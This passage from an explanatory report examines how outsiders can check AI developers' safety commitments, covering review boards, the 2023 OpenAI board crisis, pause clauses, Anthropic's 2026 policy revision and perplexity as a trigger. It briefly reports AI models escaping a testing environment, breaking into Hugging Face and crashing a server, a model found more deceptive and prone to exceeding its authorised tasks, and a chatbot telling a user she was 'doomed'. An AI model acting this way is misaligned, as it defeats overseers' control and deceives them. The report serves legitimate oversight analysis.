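| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, then advises | The chief executive or a designee |
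| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards and halt a release | Unclear, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Under the 2025 policy, decided jointly with the chief executive whether to release a model | The board of directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can elect a majority of the company's directors | A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its terms |
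| Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" | Must find a model's safety case adequate before release | Unclear, because the framework doesn't name the body |

OpenAI's committee has gained power since it began. OpenAI (2024) set it up with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Within months OpenAI had replaced that arrangement with a committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, that could delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covers the whole range of safety and security issues, not only existential ones (Fortune, 2025).

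The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's current powers when they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, followed up on those terms in September 2026 and found that Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

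The lack of staff matters because the committee gets its briefings on safety evaluations from the company's leadership. With its own technical staff, the committee could rerun a test if it doubted the result. Kolter testified in court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the company that the committee oversees. The committee also depends on the company to keep those teams going. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

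A new body can also have an impressive name and little power. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, announced in December 2025, is an advisory group of cybersecurity practitioners (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025).

Anthropic relies on an officer where other developers have a committee. In 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, who had ample competence and authority but was not independent of the company's commercial success. Under that year's policy, he and the chief executive had to share their decision with the board and the trust before releasing a model that needed stronger safeguards. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which makes them more independent, but their main power is over who sits on the board, which is a slow way to stop a release. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so a checker should compare these powers with the current text.

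Google DeepMind's framework used to name three councils: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. The company has since replaced these names with a general phrase, so an outsider can't tell which body it means or who sits on it.

### The GPT-4 test in India

A joint review board can't block a release if one of the companies behind it runs the servers and is free to ignore the board. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023, Microsoft tested a version of the model on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online, drawing on an investigation by the New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway.

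The response to the bypass was as informative as the bypass itself. Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, and confirmed it only after the New Yorker published its investigation.

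Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told a court in 2026 that the model hadn't posed a huge risk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she was concerned that before the technology became more powerful, the company needed processes that people reliably followed. The board's control over releases failed completely, and the harm was small only because this model happened not to be very dangerous.

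There were also early signs of trouble. In November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) reported the complaint after similar replies had alarmed users elsewhere. It isn't clear that this chatbot ran on GPT-4, but a review board that looked at user complaints would have had reason to ask about it months before the new Bing launched.

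Campbell was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the same case, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that Altman had not told the truth about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. TokenFeed adds that Murati checked with the company's general counsel and put the model through the board anyway. If so, the model might have skipped review had one executive not been suspicious. Musk's lawyer told the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. If that was the same model, the two accounts conflict, and the board's dated papers would show which is correct. The jury sided with OpenAI, so none of these claims is a court finding.

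### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. Its stated reason, which Fan and Nguyen quote, was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to do its job. Fortune (2024) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions. By this account, the board lacked information about the company it had authority over.

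OpenAI's board turned out to have less authority than it seemed to have. Altman returned five days after it fired him, following protests by employees. TechCrunch reported that the firing had coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, worked to restore Altman. The directors who opposed him stepped down. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to reverse the decision.

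Altman's return to OpenAI shows that people with no formal vote can overrule a board, so a checker who reads only the company's charter will miss them. Toner said that the dispute was about trust, not AI safety, so it did not test whether a board can block a dangerous model. Not all of Altman's supporters were thinking of their shares, either. Murati had complaints about him but backed his return because she believed that OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. For a review board, the checker should work out who would lose money from a refusal, and whether those people could make the refusal impossible to sustain.

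### Delayed releases in 2025 and 2026

Kolter gave the clearest evidence so far that a developer's board has changed a release. In May 2026 he testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which has reason to be sceptical, accepts this as evidence that OpenAI is honouring the committee's power to halt releases.

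The testimony would be stronger evidence if OpenAI published, for each delay, the model's name, the date, what the committee had asked for and what changed before the release. The testimony doesn't make clear whether these were two-day delays to fix a document or two-month delays to rebuild a filter. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that barely affected their plans.

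CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. To credit a board with the delay, a checker would need to know whether the Safety Advisory Group or the committee asked for it or only heard about it afterwards.

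The committee may be able to stop a release but have no say over a dangerous test. OpenAI hasn't published how it defines the "safety and security" decisions that the committee oversees. Not For Private Gain describes how OpenAI's staff responded the same summer when models escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time.

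### The fictitious study of 2009

Research ethics boards in the United States decide whether scientists may run a trial on people. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office tested three of them by inventing a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a dangerous study. According to *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012), the record of a 2009 hearing, the study involved pouring a litre of an invented product into a woman's abdomen after surgery. The investigators had modelled the product on a real one that regulators withdrew after patients died.

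The investigators gave up on two of the boards because they asked such searching questions. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the proposal, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that the third board, Coast IRB, asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the study seven to none. Coast's minutes described the device as "probably very safe".

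The hearing showed where Coast's review had failed. The proposal falsely stated that regulators had already cleared the device. A doctor on the board questioned this claim, but nobody checked it, and the doctor told the other members that the answer wouldn't change the recommendation. The chair relied on that recommendation and voted without reading the full proposal. Coast usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a study and advertised its speed. Five months later, after Congress had asked for documents, Coast's staff took seconds to find that the device didn't exist. They could have caught the error during the review, but they were in a hurry and had a commercial reason not to look.

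Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are, especially as the investigators picked boards with light paperwork. None of the three, including the two careful boards, questioned the forged licence. But the test distinguished a board that read its papers from one that didn't, which a list of members and meetings could not have done. A tester could copy the best part of the design by putting a false but easily checked claim in a fictional safety report. For example, the report could say that an outside laboratory has already tested the filters, and the tester could see whether anyone calls the laboratory.

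GAO's investigators also invented an ethics board, with a dog called Trooper as its president. The US health department registered the board and listed it in an online directory. A real company then sent the fake board a proposal for a surgical trial. The department had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and applications a month, and it didn't check whether the information was true. A listing in the directory therefore didn't prove that a board existed.

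Koustas (2009) reports in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of regulated products and soon announced that it was closing.

### Credit Suisse and powers that nobody uses

A body can supervise actively without using the power that matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them. FINMA expressed concerns for years but never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. A checker who only counted FINMA's interventions would have seen an active supervisor and missed the unused power.

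Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that supervisors must use the powers they have. That is only part of the explanation, because FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening. A bank supervisor's strongest power is to withdraw the licence, which closes the bank the supervisor is trying to keep safe. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2023, when firing the chief executive threatened to break up the company. People hesitate to use a power that does so much damage, and the people they supervise know it. A review board is more credible if it can also order another test, limit who gets access to a model, or delay a launch by two weeks.

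### A board that never objects

Over five years, Coast had reviewed 356 proposals and rejected almost none. The undercover test made that record look damning, but until then it could have meant that companies sent Coast good studies. A developer's board with no refusals may likewise be working well. It may have seen only safe models, its members may settle their objections with the engineers before the meeting, or staff may fix problems in advance because they know the board would refuse. But it may also be that nobody sends the board the hard cases, or that it approves everything.

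A board's record of approvals may be weak evidence of whether it is careful or a rubber stamp. Suppose a careful board refuses 80% of bad proposals, a rubber stamp refuses 5%, and neither refuses a good one. If one proposal in twenty is bad, the careful board has a 66% chance of approving ten in a row, and the rubber stamp has a 98% chance. A checker who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the board is a rubber stamp at only 59% after ten straight approvals. If half of the proposals were bad, the same ten approvals would raise that chance to 99%.

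The number of bad proposals that reached the board is unknown. A blind second panel can help estimate it, and a planted case like GAO's removes the need to know it. Early drafts can also show that the board influenced a release without objecting to anything, for example if engineers added a safeguard the week before a meeting and wrote that the board would expect it.

A sudden change in the number of approvals is also ambiguous. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Catholic Church once paid an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against every candidate for sainthood. Pope John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983 and then canonised more saints than all the popes of the previous five centuries combined. Weakening the office may have made this easier, but he may also have done both because he wanted more saints. Similarly, a company that abolishes its review board and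 then releases more models may have done both because it had decided to move faster.

Even the number of decisions that changed after a challenge can be misleading. Staff who know that someone is counting these changes can leave an easy fault in each proposal for the board to find, so the checker has to read what changed.

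## Checking a pause clause

With a pause clause, a developer decides in advance what would make a model too dangerous, whereas a review board decides when the case comes up. The developer writes the clause before anyone knows which model it will stop or how much the developer will lose by delaying. The advantage is that the people writing it aren't yet under pressure to launch anything. But they have to guess what the danger will look like, and somebody has to keep the promise later, when the losses from pausing are greatest.

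### The six parts of a pause clause

In June 2026 Anthropic published a post about what an industry-wide pause would require. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, the company wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A checker should look for those parts and three more: an honest measurement, the practical means to stop, and wording still in force when the developer needs it.

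| Part | Check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A valid trigger | Apply it to the developer's past models and see which ones it would have stopped, and when | A model reaches the trigger only after it has become dangerous |
| An honest measurement | Compare the test plan with the tests that staff actually ran | Staff repeat the test until the model comes in under the threshold |
| Someone obliged to act | Ask for a name, a deadline, and what happens if that person does nothing | Training carries on because nobody decided to stop it |
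| The practical means to stop | Have the developer halt a small training run and withdraw a test model | Partners or customers already have copies |
| Wording that survives the moment of need | Find out how quickly the developer could delete the clause once a model reaches the trigger | The developer rewrites the clause in the week it would apply |
| Conditions for resuming | Ask which result would end the pause, and who has to accept it | The pause ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has fixed the problem |

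A trigger can come too late even if the threshold is in the right place. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, testers examine the model every 30 days, and each round of tests takes ten days. A model that crosses the threshold on day 31 keeps training until the results arrive on day 70. The developer therefore has to either test more often or set the threshold low enough to allow for whatever the model might learn in those 39 days.

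Honest measurement is difficult because testers have many reasonable choices, such as which tools to give the model and how many attempts to allow. If five versions of a test each have an even chance of putting a borderline model under the threshold, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Results from similar tests would be related, which lowers the figure, but staff who may pick among them could still get the answer they wanted without lying. Choosing the version before running the test prevents this.

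The obligation to act matters more for training than for release. A release doesn't happen unless someone launches the model, whereas a training run continues until someone stops it. To be fail-safe, a clause about training should therefore require a signature to continue past each round of tests. (Who may order a stop, and who can overrule it, is the same problem as with a review board.)

Halting a training run is technically fairly easy, since developers save copies of a model as they go and can restart from one. The expense is the chips, which cost about as much to rent idle as in use. A developer with other useful work for them will find it easier to stop. Withdrawing a model that customers have built products on is harder, and if the developer has published the weights, it is impossible. A drill can show whether staff know how to halt a run or withdraw a model.

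A pause clause binds a developer only until the developer can change it. If the missing safeguards need six months of work and the developer can revise its framework on 30 days' notice, it has in effect promised to pause for 30 days. A stronger clause would apply any revision only to models whose training begins afterwards.

The conditions for resuming affect whether anyone starts the pause. Microsoft's clause, for example, ends the pause when mitigations are "sufficient", a term the company doesn't define. Managers who fear that a pause could last for years have a strong reason to make sure no model is ever recorded as reaching the trigger.

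### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have pause clauses with all six parts. American exchanges adopted theirs after the crash of October 1987. Under the current version, trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next trading day.

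The exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the coronavirus spread. Each halt began when the index fell past 7% and lasted 15 minutes. No official had to weigh the downsides of stopping, because the trigger was a public number and the halt followed automatically. The clause therefore operated as written. It is harder to say whether the halts reduced the harm. On 16 March the index went on to close 12% down, and nobody can know how far it would have fallen without the halt.

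China tried a similar rule in January 2016 with much worse results. Under the rule, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on 4 January, the first day it applied. They happened again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying that its harms outweighed its benefits.

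One explanation is the magnet effect. Anyone who expects the market to close soon has a reason to sell immediately, which pushes prices towards the limit. The small gap between the two thresholds probably made the rush worse, because after the first halt the market was only two percentage points from closing. The 5% threshold was also too low for such a volatile market. The index had fallen by more than 7% on several days in 2015, so testing the rule on that year's prices would have shown that it would close the market repeatedly.

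AI developers might see a version of the magnet effect. A team that expects its next model to cross a threshold may hurry to release the current one, or finish a training run before the next round of tests. A checker can look for this in the dates of launches and tests. A developer can also learn from the American rule's graded response, in which a small breach brings a short stop. For example, a first breach might pause a training run for a week of further tests before anyone has to consider a longer halt.

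Stock-market circuit breakers differ from AI pause clauses in two large ways. A circuit breaker tracks share prices, which are the very thing it is meant to control, while a capability test is only an indirect sign of danger. Also, when an exchange halts trading, every trader has to stop at once, whereas a developer that pauses under its own clause gives its rivals time to catch up.

The Chinese regulator was probably right to drop its rule after four days. Wording that stays in force when it is needed is valuable only if the rest of the clause is good. Anthropic argued something similar when it dropped its own clause.

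### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required protections. Its central promise, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could build models faster than it could put the required protections in place.

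Over two and a half years, Anthropic widened the exception to this promise and then removed the promise. Williams and Freund trace these changes for the research group GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| | First version (2023) | Second version | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to pause | Yes | Yes | No |
| When Anthropic could relax its protections | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections | No exception needed for a pause |
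| Starting point for future models | Strong protections, which Anthropic might lower | Strong protections, which Anthropic might lower | Weaker protections, which Anthropic will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead |

The wider exception could have greatly shortened Anthropic's wait. Under the first version, a rival's ordinary carelessness wasn't enough to release the company from its promise. Under the second, if the nearest rival had been three months behind and had weaker protections, Anthropic could have resumed within about three months. It had also promised that if it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

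Version 3.0 replaces the pause with several other measures. Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing the weights, have become recommendations for the whole industry. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments". Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers some models that only Anthropic's staff can use and explains why the company decided to go ahead.

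A checker who asks what would now "block training" or "block release" will find little. The reports and the roadmap inform people and may embarrass managers, but they are influencing factors rather than barriers. The closest thing to a barrier is a rule that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to proceed relies partly on how little risk it adds to what rivals are already causing. Anthropic has also committed to keeping its existing protections, but Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet that commitment.

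Anthropic has also moved its trigger for AI research. It used to have a threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, at which point it promised to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks. It has removed that threshold, and the remaining one is for a model that can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, which was previously Anthropic's definition of the next threshold up.

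### The dispute over removing the clause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the pause clause was there as a forcing function, a public target that people would work to meet because Anthropic would be embarrassed to miss it. Embarrassment can motivate a company even if everyone knows the company could change the target. Karnofsky thinks this works best when the target is ambitious but achievable, as protection against jailbreaks turned out to be.

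The old policy implied that models above the next thresholds would need protection against government-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then without pausing AI development, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

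Karnofsky also describes a grey zone in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic was in this zone when it turned on its stronger protections against jailbreaks in May 2025. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at the start of this period would have had little evidence to show a sceptical government, and he expects it would have looked alarmist while its rivals moved ahead.

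Critics mainly reply that a commitment binds nobody if the company can revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and that anyone who doubted this couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. He had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. By April 2026, according to thezvi, a prediction market on that question stood at about zero.

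Some people also relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic used the promise's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, to recruit staff who worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepts part of this. He says much of the first policy, and many employees' statements about it, made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

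The two sides agree more than they appear to. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Thezvi also thinks it was better to drop the commitment openly than to break it quietly later. Karnofsky says Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

People disagree about what a revisable commitment is worth. Karnofsky points out that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and that it took a year, so Anthropic could hardly revise the policy whenever it liked. A delay that long would be a real obstacle to changing the policy during a crisis that lasted a few weeks. But the delay came entirely from inside the company, where the people who could approve the change were the same people the clause was meant to restrain.

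Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think that dropping the clause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and a report admitting high risk won't draw the same reaction. They worry less about this than others do, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause. As they see it, the company could have kept the clause and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option to a promise that the company wouldn't keep, and they value the new reports. They also say that Anthropic still assesses itself, and that it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

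Karnofsky's point about measurement is the most important one for a checker, and it applies to any clause with a severe penalty. It is also the most believable, because it is awkward for an employee to admit. A developer could fix the problem by removing the penalty, but it could also give the measurement to people who lose nothing if the result is bad. In February Karnofsky said that Anthropic had almost no experience with outside review and was still working out who could do it. Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from METR and other organisations, so inexperience is now a weaker reason not to rely on outside review.

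Having no fixed threshold also has a drawback. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Even a somewhat arbitrary threshold can be useful if it makes people stop and assess the danger.

### Did a clause cause the stop?

To conclude that a clause caused a developer to stop, a checker needs to know that the developer wrote the clause before getting the test result, that the result met the trigger, and that the decision-makers relied on the clause. The best evidence would be an internal memo in which someone argues for launching and a colleague answers that the clause forbids it. Such a memo would show that the company wanted to go ahead. If there is no such memo, the company may have stopped for another reason, such as an unfinished product, a chip shortage or a worried customer.

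Anthropic came close to a pause in May 2025, when it turned on its ASL-3 protections. Its policy required them for a model that might be over the threshold, and Anthropic had them ready. Karnofsky's account suggests that the policy caused much of the work behind the protections, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held the model back if the classifiers had been a month late. Launch plans from early 2025 might show this, if they made the release date depend on the classifiers. Thezvi is more suspicious and says that Anthropic changed some of its requirements when they became inconvenient. A checker would therefore want to compare the standard that Anthropic met in May with the one it had originally set.

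**OpenAI, September 2026.** OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so there is no obvious threshold that the model could have crossed. The one clause that might apply is the disputed requirement for safeguards against misalignment in models with High cybersecurity capability. If OpenAI relied on that clause, the release documents should cite it. If it used an unpublished standard instead, it matters whether anyone had written that standard down before the tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and scores for both models on the same tests would show whether it had fixed the problem or lowered its standards.

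OpenAI's framework has a clause covering training that applies when a model reaches its Critical threshold. A halt after a Critical rating would be a much clearer case than GPT-6.1 Astra, as long as a checker could see the dates of the rating and the halt, and what OpenAI required before resuming.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays at once, and news reports differ on what the company delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also describes a delay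 to training. The passages of Amodei's essay that Johnson quotes show that there were also separate limits on release and on use inside the company.

| What Anthropic held back | Its stated reason | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training of its next model | To secure the weights and improve alignment | After at least six weeks, or later if progress by January isn't satisfactory |
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse were below the standard it wanted | When the classifiers have improved |
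| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date or test given |

None of these delays seems to come from a written pause clause, because Anthropic had removed its clause nine months earlier. Ortutay quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident or concern prompted the training delay, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The pause on releases looks more like a clause being applied, because it has a measurement (of the classifiers), a consequence and a condition for resuming. Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to keeping its existing classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. But Amodei referred to the standard "that we believe more capable models require", which sounds like a new judgement. Part of the concern was also hacking, which isn't one of version 3.0's risk categories.

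A checker could settle this by finding out whether Anthropic set the standard for its classifiers before testing them. If it did, the pause on releases followed a rule, even if the rule wasn't in the published policy. Otherwise, managers decided to pause releases and explained why afterwards.

There were other reasons to announce a delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market eleven days earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters that day, and that a coalition had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down since September, when he wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and his new essay presents Anthropic's actions as a demonstration of the laws he wants. The delay therefore had some political value to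 the company. It didn't frighten investors either, as the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

Anthropic still seems to have given up a lot by delaying. It was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Lotz quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But an outsider can't verify the six weeks without knowing when Anthropic had planned to start. A dated training plan or chip booking would help, and so would the outside evaluators now working inside the company.

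Dates would also help in checking another possible cause of the delay. Nolan reported rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This doesn't contradict Amodei, since a discovery isn't a security incident. But if Anthropic made the discovery shortly before it decided to delay training, "proactive" would be an incomplete description of the decision.

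Both sides of the argument over version 3.0 made predictions that bear on this pause. Karnofsky didn't believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, since Anthropic did slow down, but apparently not because of its policy. Thezvi promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks is probably too short to count as extended, but a second delay in January might be enough. He also wrote that he expected more from companies taking a stand when a situation arises than from their promises to take one later, and the November pause fits that well.

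A pause of this kind depends on the people in charge wanting it. Anthropic could manage a six-week pause, but the clause it deleted might have required one lasting years, so the episode doesn't show that the company would have kept its old promise. Outsiders also learn little from it about what would make the company pause again.

Anthropic has announced one new rule that looks more like a clause, with a trigger, a consequence and an end. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. (Amodei suggests that a law might require 60 to 90 days.) But the wait ends on a date, so the model doesn't have to pass any test, and Anthropic presumably decides which models advance the frontier. The first things to check are what staff do in the 14 days and whether a bad result would extend the wait.

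Amodei also makes a much bigger promise in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but says he thinks AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The trigger is a change in what the company's leaders believe, which nobody else can measure, and the leaders would stand to lose a great deal of money by changing their minds.

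### Perplexity as a trigger

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. That suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

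A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (or, more exactly, each next token, which may be part of a word). If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity on the passage is:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the model's perplexity on the passage is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below until they have the right safeguards.

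As a trigger, perplexity resembles a share index in some ways. It is a single number that takes little compute to calculate, and developers can track it throughout a training run instead of waiting for a round of tests. Measuring it also leaves testers fewer choices than testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. If all the leading developers accepted the limit, no company would fall behind the others by stopping. That risk was the main problem with Anthropic's old clause.

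Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This can make the model much better at writing software or carrying out a long plan without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable, and more dangerous, without changing its perplexity.

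A developer that wanted to stay above the limit might easily game the number by training its model to be slightly worse at predicting the kind of text in the test, which few customers would notice. Developers would also have to agree on a fixed set of unpublished text and on a common unit, such as perplexity per character, because models divide words into tokens differently.

Kaplan's first objection is the most serious because it is about whether the trigger is valid. Developers can test it, for example by comparing the perplexity of twenty past models with their results on tests of dangerous capabilities. If the two are closely correlated, perplexity is a reasonable trigger. If models with the same perplexity differ widely in what they can do, any limit will either miss some dangerous models or stop many harmless ones. The comparison has to include models trained with a lot of reinforcement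 learning, since the correlation is most likely to fail for them.

For now, perplexity seems better suited to starting an investigation than to deciding on a pause. If perplexity fell below an agreed number, the clause could require the developer to run the full set of dangerous-capability tests within two weeks, and whether it pauses could depend on the results. Perplexity suits this role because it takes little compute to measure and gives an early signal that a model has improved.

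An agreed limit would also have to deal with cheating. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a company which secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. A developer could report the perplexity of last year's model and say nothing about the one it is training now. Its rivals could not know unless someone they trusted could inspect the company's computers.

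## Who does the checking, and with what access

To check a safety commitment, a developer can use internal auditors, hire an outside firm, or let outside evaluators work in its offices. A regulator can also demand answers, and employees can report a promise their company has broken.

| Checker | What it can see | Who pays | What it may publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything, including old logs | The developer | Usually nothing outside the company | Only if the board grants it |
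| Hired outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the developer | Often an overall result or a summary | None, unless the developer has promised to wait for a pass |
| Embedded evaluator | Work in progress, internal tools and staff, within agreed limits | The developer, donors or the evaluator | Its own report, after redactions | None |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Mostly taxpayers | Depends on the law | Yes in the EU; in California it can only seek fines |
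| Employee | Whatever the job reveals | The developer | Reports to officials, with legal protection in some cases | None directly |

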